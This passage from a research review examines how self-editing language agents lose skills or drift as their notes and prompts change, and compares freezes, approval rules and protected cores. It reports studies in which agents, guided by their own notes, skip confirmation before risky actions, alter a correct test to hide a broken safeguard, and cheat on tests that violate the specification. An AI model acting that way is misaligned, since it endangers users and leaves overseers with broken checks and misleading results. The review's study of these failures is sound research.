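Readers can use the frozen copies to work out how an early freeze would have affected GEPA, though Chen and colleagues do not calculate this.

On the workflow stream, freezing GEPA after the first block of 50 tasks would have left the agent with nearly twice the gain it had after the second. After the first block, GEPA was 15.5 points above its starting level on incomplete requests and about 1.3 points above on complete ones, an average gain of 8.4 points. The 1.3 is inferred from the gain on complete requests, which averaged 3.9 points over the two tests and was 6.5 at the second. After the second block, the gains were 2.5 points on incomplete requests and 6.5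 on complete ones, an average of 4.5.

On the domain stream, stopping self-editing early would have been a mistake. After the first block, GEPA had gained 4.7 points on ScienceWorld and lost 5.5 on BFCL. On BIRD, it had lost between 0 and 3.6 points; the published averages don't give the exact figure. Its average over all three was therefore between 0.3 and 1.5 points below the start, but by the end of the stream it was 6.2 points above.

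The same method gives an answer for the topic stream:

| Stream | GEPA frozen after the first block (calculated) | GEPA after the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | +1.2 | −1.7 |
| Workflow | +8.4 | +4.5 |
| Domain | −1.5 to −0.3 | +6.2 |

GEPA also gained from continuing on the compound stream, finishing 5.8 points up. Further editing therefore helped on the two streams that introduced unfamiliar tools and harmed performance on the two whose later tasks used the same tools as earlier ones.

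Developers could still freeze the agent at deployment and keep the 6.2 points if it had first practised in all three domains, because the scores at the end of the stream also come from frozen copies. An early freeze fails on this stream because the agent has practised only one of the three kinds of work it will face.

When Chen and colleagues mixed the four kinds of task from the compound stream in random order during practice, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 to 0.9 points, and it finished below its starting level on both databases. ReasoningBank's gain changed little, from 2.8 to 2.3 points, and Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9. Pham and colleagues found that the same procedure can produce very good and very bad playbooks, so the size of GEPA's drop may be partly due to chance.

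*EvoLink-Bench* (2026), which directly compares frozen and evolving agents, also found that the benefit of continued editing depends on the tasks. In one comparison, continued editing raised the overall score by 3.46 points, but when the tasks from one domain were excluded, it lowered the score by 1.68 points.

### How an agent unlearned to ask questions

GEPA's loss on the workflow stream came from a rule about asking for missing information. For example, if a user wants a flight but gives no date, the agent should ask for one. Before any practice, the agent asked for missing details in about 4% to 6% of episodes with incomplete requests. It usually guessed and called a function instead. After the first block, it asked in 29.8% of episodes.

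In the second block, every request was complete and the benchmark penalised unnecessary questions. GEPA rewrote the prompt to tell the agent to act without asking. When the researchers tested the agent on incomplete requests again, it asked questions in only 11.2% of episodes and had lost 13 of the 15.5 points it had gained.

A rule to ask when a detail is missing and otherwise go ahead would suit both kinds of request. With the earlier prompt, the agent already scored slightly above the starting level on complete requests, so the rule about asking did no measurable harm there. But the agent saw no incomplete requests in the second block, so it got no feedback on what it lost by changing the rule.

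GEPA can also drop old rules when it makes room for new ones. On the topic stream, the first database's rules fell from 100% of the prompt to 40%, and a 7.5-point gain on that database became a 2.0-point loss. On the compound stream, GEPA condensed seven sections about databases into one, cutting 3,386 characters to 1,034, and the gain on the second database fell from 4.0 points to zero.

Chen and colleagues see this compression as a cause of forgetting, much like the context collapse in the ACE experiments. The evidence is mixed. On the compound stream, the rules from the first database also shrank, to 15% of the prompt, yet the agent kept 6.0 of the 7.0 points it had gained on that database. Some databases may need only a short general rule, while others depend on details that a summary leaves out.

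On the domain stream, GEPA happened to add new sections to the prompt and keep all six ScienceWorld sections word for word. It showed no forgetting, and its ScienceWorld gain rose from 4.7 to 7.5 points. GEPA's design doesn't guarantee that it will add to a prompt rather than compress it, so developers can't rely on this outcome.

### Guidance that reaches the wrong task

A rule can do harm on tasks it wasn't written for. After the two database blocks of the compound stream, GEPA's prompt included an instruction to explore the environment and test work before submitting an answer. This is sensible for database queries, but on incomplete BFCL requests it encouraged the agent to call lookup functions when it should have asked the user a question. Before the agent had practised on any of those requests, its accuracy on them had fallen 6.8 points below the starting level.

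*Semantic Projection for Continual Self-Evolution of Language Agents* (2026) calls this kind of loss procedural interference and says it carries over into later tasks when all the tasks share one skill text. Even harmless-looking text can have a large effect. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA in reverse to find an instruction that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. GEPA was searching for the most damaging text it could find, so ordinary notes should do much less harm.

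ReasoningBank avoids some of this interference by retrieving one lesson at a time. But it always retrieves the closest match, even when nothing in memory is relevant. On the compound stream, it gave the agent database lessons for every incomplete BFCL request until the BFCL blocks began, and accuracy fell to as much as 3.2 points below its starting level.

A minimum similarity score would block some of those lessons, but it would not solve the problem on the workflow stream, where complete and incomplete requests mention the same functions in nearly the same language. On the researchers' similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the closest match to a request scored about 0.84 on average, whether it came from the same group or the other one. By the end of the stream, 52% of incomplete requests retrieved a lesson from a complete request. ReasoningBank's gain on incomplete requests fell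 from 12.5 to 4.5 points.

On the domain stream, where the tasks were easy to tell apart, the agent never retrieved a lesson from another domain for a kind of task it had already practised, and ReasoningBank showed no forgetting.

### An approval test with no memory of old tasks

Meta-Harness accepts an edit only if the edit raises accuracy on validation tasks from the current part of the stream. On the topic and workflow streams, this check rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Removing the check raised the loss across blocks from 0.3 to 3.1 points on the topic stream and from 0.5 to 5.5 points on the workflow stream.

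The check worked partly by preventing change. On the workflow stream, Meta-Harness finished with a gain of 11.5 points on incomplete requests, far more than either of the other methods retained. It never improved on complete requests, where it finished 2.0 points below its starting level. Its average gain of 4.8 points was still slightly higher than those of the methods that kept changing.

On the compound stream, a harmful edit passed the same check. Meta-Harness had written a rule against guessing missing details into its prompt, memory and skill files, and the agent asked for them in 60.8% of episodes with incomplete requests. During the next block, the edit replaced the text in all three places with instructions to call functions immediately. The agent then asked in only 8.5% of such episodes, and accuracy on incomplete requests fell by 10.2 points.

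The edit passed because the validation tasks at that point included only complete requests. An approval rule can protect what an agent has learned only if it also includes tests on earlier kinds of task. This requires keeping a growing set of old tasks and rerunning them for every proposed edit, so checking each edit takes more computation as the agent takes on more kinds of work.

### EvoPathBench: severe losses in a minority of runs

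EvoPathBench tests similar problems with much shorter streams. Lin and colleagues simulated six kinds of market and built 1,800 streams, each giving a trading agent five chances to update its guidance. Some streams repeat one kind of market to test how well the agent learns. Others switch to unrelated markets to test for forgetting, or change a relationship the agent has already learned to test whether it updates the rule.

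Gains usually shrank when the researchers changed how the agent saw the market or which opponents it faced. SkillBoost, the strongest method, kept only about a third of its gain. SkillGrad and SkillOpt both did worse than an agent that stored nothing, with SkillGrad falling from a gain of 0.555 on the benchmark's scale under familiar conditions to a loss of 0.383.

Forgetting was less common than these results might suggest. After three updates on unrelated markets, SkillOpt's performance on the original market had declined in 20.8% of cases. The agent that stored nothing declined in 23.6% of cases, which must reflect ordinary variation between runs because it had nothing to forget. But SkillOpt's worst losses were larger, averaging 12.7 in the worst tenth of cases, compared with 7.5 for the agent that stored nothing. SkillBoost's performance improved on average after the unrelated updates,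 but still declined in 21.3% of cases.

An average can therefore make continued editing look safer than it is. Developers who see no decline in one stream have learned little about the rare run in which the agent loses a skill it needs.

None of the methods reliably revised a rule after the market changed. The agent that extracted a rule from each episode did best after two updates, but it did worse than the baseline on the tests of learning. None of the improvements was statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The test was demanding because the agents had only two opportunities to learn that the old rule had stopped working.

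The agents often wrote better edits than the ones they kept. Lin and colleagues tested every proposed edit on separate tasks, including those the agents had rejected. When an agent proposed four edits instead of one, its best proposal improved by 0.496. But the gap between that proposal and the one it kept grew by 0.163, and its gain under changed conditions fell by 1.463.

A stricter acceptance rule halved the rate of harmful updates, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but it also missed improvements 16.5% of the time, whereas the permissive rule missed none. The system's own validation agreed with the separate tests only about 56% of the time under both rules, so the stricter rule identified good edits no more accurately and helped mainly by accepting fewer edits. The agent's gain rose by 0.368 under familiar conditions and by 1.420 under changed ones.

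### Hippo: four hundred coding tasks

Performance can also decline when the kind of task stays the same, because the agent keeps adding to its memory. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol on 450 software tasks. The agents worked through most of the tasks in a fixed order, updating their memories as they went. At intervals, the study tested them again on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks they had not seen, without updating their memories.

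AWM and ReasoningBank both helped at first. As their memories grew, their success rates fell, eventually below that of an agent without memory on both sets of tasks. This happened sooner on the unseen tasks.

Hippo, the researchers' own system, kept its advantage. These were the results after 400 learning tasks:

| Agent | First 50 tasks | 50 unseen tasks | Entries in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippo | 86% | 82% | 83 |
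| Hippo, adding entries but never deleting | 72% | 66% | not reported |
| Better of AWM and ReasoningBank | 62% | 60% | 270 (AWM), 665 (ReasoningBank) |

Hippo leads the better of the two older methods by 24 and 22 points, but its lead over an agent with no memory must be smaller, because that agent was outscoring both older methods by then. The experiment also used only one model and one task order, with 50 tasks in each test set. Ye and colleagues found that task order can change the results of such methods, so another order might produce a different curve.

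Hippo learns by comparing eight attempts at the same task, all made with the same memory. A model judges each attempt and writes a reflection on every failure and on any success it attributes to bad reasoning. Hippo then compares the attempts and writes a lesson, including when it applies. It checks the lesson against similar ones in memory, and can discard it as a duplicate or replace older entries that overlap or conflict with it.

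Lessons were most useful when some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. On WebArena's simulated websites, scores rose by 23.0 points on tasks that received lessons from mostly successful sets of attempts, but by only 3.3 points when all eight attempts behind a lesson had failed.

An earlier version of Hippo shows how a lesson from a lucky success can harm later tasks. The agent had to find software projects with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, and the expected answer was "N/A". Hippo saved the advice to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this lesson on three related tasks whose answers were real projects, and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version learned to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and it succeeded every time. By then, Song and colleagues had stopped drawing lessons from lucky successes and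 had also stopped showing the lesson writer the correct answer, so either change could explain the improvement.

### Less freedom to rewrite, and permission to delete

Song and colleagues compared several ways of updating Hippo's memory across the five WebArena sites they used. The agent without memory succeeded on 64.2% of attempts. With Hippo, it succeeded on 72.9% when Hippo could add and delete entries, and 70.1% when Hippo could only add them. When Hippo could also edit and merge existing entries directly, the success rate fell to 54.6%, which is 9.6 percentage points lower than without memory.

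The ACE experiments also favoured small additions over rewriting. Hippo's results suggest that deletion can matter too, especially on a long stream. Deleting entries as well as adding them made a difference of less than 3 points on WebArena, but 14 to 16 points after 400 coding tasks. Keeping every old entry to prevent forgetting might therefore have the opposite effect, because a useful lesson is harder to retrieve from a crowded memory.

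*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, also reports that repeatedly summarised memories help at first but later do more harm than good. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an agent that kept updating its memory came to perform worse than an agent with no memory. The same agent's performance stayed steady when its memory was frozen. Developers who can't maintain a memory as carefully as Hippo does may get better results if they stop adding to it.

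Hippo attempts each task eight times to learn from it, and its success rates don't reflect this extra work. On four of the WebArena sites, the agent without memory solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, while Hippo averaged 71.8% on a single attempt. If an agent can tell when it has succeeded, retrying may be just as good for a task that comes up only once. Hippo's lessons are more useful when similar tasks recur, as they do on WebArena. Hippo's judge had the correct answers during learning on WebArena but not on SWE-bench Verified, where Hippo still raised the share of bugs fixed from 81.5% to 88.5%.

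### Keeping lessons apart

Another way to limit interference is to divide an agent's memory by kind of task. In *RIZZ*, Goel, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) built a system that labels each task and sends it to a branch of memory for that kind of task. Each branch holds successful examples, rules and common mistakes. The system adds branches as new kinds of task appear, so nobody has to set the number in advance.

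With Claude Haiku 4.5, RIZZ raised the average score on TRACE, a sequence of very different tasks, from 63.7 to 70.6 out of 100. The researchers froze its memory before the test, so freezing it at deployment would keep this gain. On τ-Bench, where the agent handles retail and airline customers, RIZZ gained 4.8 points, compared with 1.8 for ACE. ACE scored only 4.7 on TRACE because its playbook outgrew the model's context window, not because of interference. A limit on the playbook's size might have prevented this.

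Separate branches help only if the system can tell which branch a task belongs to. RIZZ kept the different kinds of task in TRACE apart, but these are as different as arithmetic and meeting summaries. Goel and colleagues did not test it on tasks like the two kinds of BFCL request, which look almost the same but need opposite responses. To separate those, the system would have to detect a missing detail before choosing a branch, and detecting it would already show that the agent should ask.

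## What each kind of ban would remove

How much a ban lowers performance depends on what learning it stops and what can replace that learning. The table gives the closest measurement for each of the four bans, as a change in success rate in percentage points. A minus sign means the agent would do worse under the ban. *EvoDisco* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), cited in the last row, tested an agent with its memory frozen after practice.

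| System | Total ban | Deployment freeze | Approval rule | Protected core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, ALFWorld | −22 (GPT-3), −1.5 (GPT-4o-mini) | the same, if it covers notes between attempts | not measured | not measured |
| ExpeL, ALFWorld | −19 | −5 (no notes between retries) | not measured | not measured |
| AWM | −20.5 (WebArena, GPT-4), +0.7 (GPT-5-mini) | −2.9 to +1.5 (Mind2Web steps) | not measured | not measured |
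| ReasoningBank, WebArena | −8.3 to −4.6 (2025), −1.5 (GPT-5-mini) | not measured | not measured | the same as a total ban, if it locks the system prompt |
| ACE | −17.1 (AppWorld average) | −2.3 (AppWorld average) | +16.0 (frozen playbooks, 11 combinations) | not measured |
| Agent Skill Induction | −7.7 (WebArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0 (real websites) | +4 to +6 (shopping site) | not measured |
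| GEPA, changing tasks | −3.7 | −7.7 to +3.9 (frozen after the first block) | not measured | −3.7, if it locks the prompt |
| EvoDisco, held-out tasks | −35.7 (ALFWorld), −4.6 to −2.2 (three other benchmarks) | not measured | not measured | not measured |

The approval figures compare guidance that passed an automatic check with unchecked guidance. No experiment has measured the effect of requiring a person to approve every edit.

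### A total ban and its substitutes

A total ban would stop every system in the table. Agents would lose the most on tasks with hidden facts that stay true from one task to the next, as in ALFWorld and AppWorld, and the least on WebArena, where newer models need little help.

Developers could make up some of the loss. Human-curated skills added 16.6 points in SkillsBench, so instructions from people are the strongest substitute where the work is predictable enough for someone to write them. If the ban covers only text that a model writes, developers could also use cleaned-up records like those a simple program produced in the AWM experiments.

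An agent can use raw records of its past work without writing anything, but reading them takes many tokens. On EvoPathBench, the trading benchmark, Lin and colleagues gave one agent its recent history without a summary. It gained 0.540 on familiar kinds of task, about a third of what SkillBoost gained, and did slightly worse than an agent with no history when conditions changed. It used 142 million tokens, compared with 34 million for the agent with no history and 121 million for SkillBoost. But it rarely got much worse at what it had already learned. Its losses in the worst tenth of cases averaged 2.0, compared with 7.5 for the agent with no history.

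Raw records can also be safer than notes, which matters if safety is the reason for the ban. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a risky task, such as a change to a payment system, where the agent could find a reason to check first if it looked around.

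Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of scenarios. With the raw transcript of the same chore, the rates ranged from 10% to 60%. Notes often leave out the setting in which the user gave permission, which a transcript keeps.

The difference was larger in a second experiment. Agents spent ten sessions updating outdated software tests, which was right because the code was correct. But in the next task, the test was correct and had caught a broken safeguard. In 82.3% of episodes with its notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 0.8% with the transcripts and 3.2% with no memory.

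But transcripts did as much harm as notes in one kind of task. When agents had to carry out a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful, Sonnet 4.6 went ahead unsafely about 83% of the time with either transcripts or notes. A total ban that still let agents see their old transcripts would therefore reduce this risk a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others.

### A deployment freeze

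A freeze stops the agent from recording new routines or repairing functions after practice ends. With frozen guidance, ACE kept 87% of its gain on average but only about half on the harder tasks, and AWM kept 83% of its gain on unfamiliar kinds of website. Freezing early helped GEPA on some streams of tasks and hurt it on others.

Liu and colleagues add a test of EvoDisco on four benchmarks, with GPT-5-mini as the agent. EvoDisco stores its experience as linked memories. After each practice task, a language model writes new memories and links. At intervals, a small separate neural network chooses one of four ways to reorganise them: combining related memories into a general one, splitting a memory that covers too much, linking memories that belong together, or changing the links that record causes and the order of events. Reorganising stops after 80% of the practice tasks, but the agent keeps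 writing memories until practice ends. The researchers then freeze everything and test the agent on unseen tasks.

On ALFWorld, EvoDisco succeeded on 77.7% of tasks during practice, compared with 56.7% for an agent without memory. On the 140 held-out tasks, with its memory frozen, it succeeded on 88.6%, compared with 52.9% for the agent without memory. Gains on held-out tasks were much smaller on the other benchmarks. Success rose from 32.5% to 35.0% on WebShop, from 72.7% to 77.3% on computer administration and from 84.9% to 87.1% on database work. These are differences of five, seven and three tasks, so chance could account for any of them.

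On ALFWorld, the frozen agent's lead over the agent without memory is larger than its lead during practice, partly because the practice score includes early tasks, when there was little in memory. A fairer comparison is with the last fifth of practice, when the agent was still adding memories and led by 23.8 points. After the freeze, it led by 35.7. The tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that freezing helped, but it gives no sign that the agent needed to keep adding memories. Liu and colleagues did not test an agent that kept learning during the held-out tasks, so the effect of the freeze is unmeasured.

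The gain also did not depend much on reorganising the network cleverly. When random changes to the network replaced EvoDisco's four operations, the frozen agent still solved 82.1% of the held-out ALFWorld tasks. Most of the benefit came from storing the experience. Freezing can also preserve a harmful memory. On the database tasks, the agent scored 11 to 12 points lower with the frozen memories of three rival methods than with no memory.

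These results suggest that a freeze reduces performance only slightly when practice resembles the job. Further learning can also fail to help. In *AlphaDiana*'s (2026) tests of a Qwen model on competition mathematics, accuracy levelled off or fell over later attempts as memory accumulated, even though those attempts could reuse earlier solutions.

The opposing argument is that benchmarks leave out much of what an agent could learn in a long job. EvoDisco practised on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks before being tested on the same kinds of task. An agent that handles a company's invoices can't practise beforehand on the habits of new suppliers or on a rule the finance department introduces later. Most of the experiments also end after a few hundred tasks, too soon to show how much an agent would gain from learning such details over a year. Dong and colleagues point out that earlier tests of skills did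 not vary what an agent remembers between sessions, and they consider it an open question whether memory alone can recover the benefit of a skill.

There is little direct evidence from long deployments. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that stored 483 cases, each with a problem, a solution and an outcome, over 23 days of use. This shows that such an agent can be built and run, but not whether the cases improved its work. The Hippo experiment, one of the longest controlled comparisons, gives some support to each side, because the older methods' memories became a burden over 400 tasks while Hippo's stayed useful.

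Developers could get most of both benefits for a particular job by letting the agent learn during a trial period at the actual workplace and then freezing its guidance. Each later change in the work would require another trial period, so this approach suits an office with stable procedures better than one whose software changes every week.

### An approval rule

An approval rule delays every lasting form of learning but doesn't have to stop any of them. Even when an agent learns quickly, the delay has little effect over a long job. Suppose a set of notes raises an agent's success rate by 20 points, and the reviewer approves them 40 tasks late, about as long as AWM took to make most of its improvement on the map tasks. The delay causes about eight more failures, which lowers the average success rate over 1,000 tasks by less than one point.

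The same delay removes more of the benefit if the notes go out of date quickly. If the website changes every 50 tasks, each approved note is in use for only 10 of them, and the average benefit drops from 20 points to 4.

An approval rule would fit the schedule in *FilingLoop* (2026), a test of agents that review and revise company disclosures. A separate editor updates each agent's skill only between batches of work, and each update applies only to tasks that haven't started, so a reviewer could check the edit between batches too.

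Automatic checks can catch some faults before anyone tests an edit. In *MedSkill-E²* (2026), a system for medical agents, the editor can change the main text of a skill but not its reference files, code or data. It can add and delete only a limited number of lines, and it must keep the passages that the developers want to preserve. One check verifies new identifiers and links. Another checks whether the original materials support the change and whether a rule still applies in the right circumstances. If an edit fails, the system repairs it once, and if it fails again, the system doesn't test it.

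These checks can show that an edit is well formed and has a source, but not that it works. *EVISKILL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits that another system had derived from its trajectories by rerunning the tasks that had prompted them. Some edits helped, some made no difference and some made the agent worse at the task they were meant to fix. The paper also found useful edits inside larger revisions that had failed a validation test. An approval rule that accepts or rejects whole revisions can therefore discard useful edits along with bad ones.

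EviSkill tests each edit separately. It returns the agent to the point where a problem arose in an old attempt, adds the edit and lets the agent continue from there. A model compares the new actions with the old ones and accepts the edit, rejects it or sends it back for correction. Together, the accepted edits must then improve the agent's overall score on separate tasks. If they don't, EviSkill can keep the promising ones in a working copy for further practice, while the approved version stays unchanged.

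Many updates that pass even a strict test don't help. On EvoPathBench, only 29.5% of the updates that passed the stricter acceptance rule improved performance on new tasks, compared with 9.3% under the permissive rule.

Reading the notes might not be enough to catch the dangerous ones. Some notes in the experiment by Liang and colleagues would worry a careful reader, such as an instruction not to ask before deletions and to "Just proceed." Others look like sound technical advice, such as a note that the code is frozen and that the agent should update any test that conflicts with it. That note accurately described the repairs and became dangerous only when the code was wrong and the test was right.

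Liang and colleagues had a model rate how much permission each note gave, on a five-level scale from one action on one occasion to irreversible actions affecting other people. It rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. Yet the ratings did not consistently predict which agents would act unsafely. Rejecting every overly broad note would therefore remove nearly all of them, and the ratings would give a reviewer little help in identifying the dangerous ones. Testing a note on tasks where it should not apply makes more sense, and Tang and colleagues' approval system does this with cases chosen to break each lesson.

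None of these studies measured how well people judge such notes, so the case for human review rests on indirect evidence, such as the value of curated skills. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that adding a rule to a skill changed coding agents' behaviour most when the rule named a command or file path that the old version had not mentioned. Unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect, and deleting a rule made agents less likely to follow it. A reviewer with little time should therefore look for new commands and deleted rules before considering the length of an edit.

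Reviewers also have to check notes before they take effect. After a single session of repairing tests, Sonnet 4.6's notes led it to hide the broken safeguard in 52% of episodes, so a monthly audit of notes already in use would catch them too late.

### A protected core

A protected core would still allow ExpeL's rules, ACE's playbook and the function libraries, if the scaffold stores them outside the protected text. GEPA could no longer rewrite the protected prompt, and ReasoningBank would have to store its lessons elsewhere. Ye and colleagues let agents rewrite their own system prompts and found no improvement, so there is little reason to expect performance to fall much.

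Tallam's first experiment suggests that the protected text may not still control the agent when the agent's own notes sit beside it. Most of a behavioural shift remained after the original self-description was restored. Another model scored how well the agent's answers matched its current self-description, and the score fell from 7.0 before the changes to 3.6 after the restoration.

A follow-up pilot by Tallam comes closer to testing a protected core, because its memories did not form under an edited self-description. It used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten questions about workplace security, such as how to handle a lost laptop. One condition kept the original, cautious self-description and added 50 short technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Another rewrote the description to favour directness and added no memory. Tallam treats the first condition as a restoration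 after an edit. Because the 50 items were written beforehand and stayed the same throughout, that condition also shows what happens when the description is fixed and only memory is added.

The unrelated memory changed the answers about as much as rewriting the description did. On a measure where 0 means no difference in meaning, GPT-4o-mini's answers changed by 0.149 with the memory and 0.153 with the new description. Claude's changed by 0.145 and 0.130, respectively. The memory also shortened GPT-4o-mini's answers from an average of 1,580 characters to 575, perhaps because the stored answers were short.

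This is evidence that keeping the text fixed doesn't keep behaviour constant, but it is weak evidence of danger. The pilot measured how much the answers changed, not whether the advice got worse. It also didn't measure how much answers differ between identical runs, so some of the change could be ordinary variation.

The evidence of danger comes from Liang and colleagues, whose agents became far less careful when the researchers added notes to a session without editing the agent's fixed instructions. More capable models did not always resist better. On ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes from legitimate test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the experiment, rose only from 18% to 19%. The researchers did not vary the fixed instructions, so they did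 not test whether a protected rule to confirm every payment would have held.

A clearer protected goal sometimes helps. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) compared two system prompts in simulated stock trading, only one of which stated that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. GPT-5-Mini consistently kept to its goal with that statement in the prompt but had trouble doing so without it. Developers who choose a protected core should therefore state in it what matters most, instead of relying on a general statement of purpose.

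The distinction between memory and instruction doesn't help much here, because a remembered fact such as "the user dislikes confirmation requests" and an instruction such as "do not ask for confirmation" can both lead an agent to skip a check. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases that build up in memory. It recommends regularly comparing memories with an unalterable log of raw observations to address the related problem of memories losing accuracy. A ban is safest if it treats any saved text that the scaffold gives the model as a possible instruction.

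### What current agents may write

Most agents used in 2026 let the model write its own notes by default, but they differ in how far they separate those notes from the user's instructions.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write their instructions in CLAUDE.md, although they can ask Claude to add to it. Claude keeps a separate "auto memory" of corrections, preferences and project details, which is on by default in local sessions. Claude decides what to save, and users can read, edit or delete the notes or switch the feature off. An organisation can also install a central CLAUDE.md that individual developers can't exclude with the usual setting, though a session that loads no CLAUDE.md files skips this one too.

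According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically approves writes to its protected paths only in a mode that bypasses permission prompts and in some planning sessions. The bypass mode also automatically approves writes to the .claude folder, where a project can keep its CLAUDE.md.

Anthropic describes the user's instructions and Claude's notes as context that Claude tries to follow, so neither is binding, and it warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. The program enforces permission rules, however, whatever the model decides. In the payment example, a note that tells the agent not to ask for confirmation could outweigh a sentence in CLAUDE.md, but it could not switch off a permission prompt. For the few actions that would do serious damage, an enforced prompt gives better protection than a read-only goal statement.

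*Which File Does What?* explains that in Nous Research's Hermes Agent, the user writes the personality file, SOUL.md, and the project instructions. The agent writes MEMORY.md, for what it has learned, and USER.md, for what it knows about the user. It can also save skills. If the user switches on an optional setting, the agent must wait for approval before it saves memories. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes the same setting for skills.

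Hermes loads the agent's notes into the system prompt at the start of a session and doesn't update them there until the next one. A bad note can affect every session after the one in which it was written. Because the notes are part of the system prompt, a ban on editing "the system prompt" would have to specify whether it covered them or only the user's files.

OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, separates them least. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* puts the operating instructions, persona, user profile, long-term memory and skills in one folder, which is also the default working folder for the agent's file tools. The page marks none of these files as read-only. According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, the operating instructions include the agent's safety guidelines. OpenClaw keeps its configuration and passwords elsewhere, but the agent's tools can still reach other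 parts of the computer unless the user turns on sandboxing.

OpenClaw sets up a repository for each new workspace if Git, a program that records changes to files, is installed. A user who commits the files regularly can see what the agent changed and undo it, but this doesn't prevent bad edits. To protect a core set of instructions, the user would have to make those files read-only and keep the agent from changing that permission.
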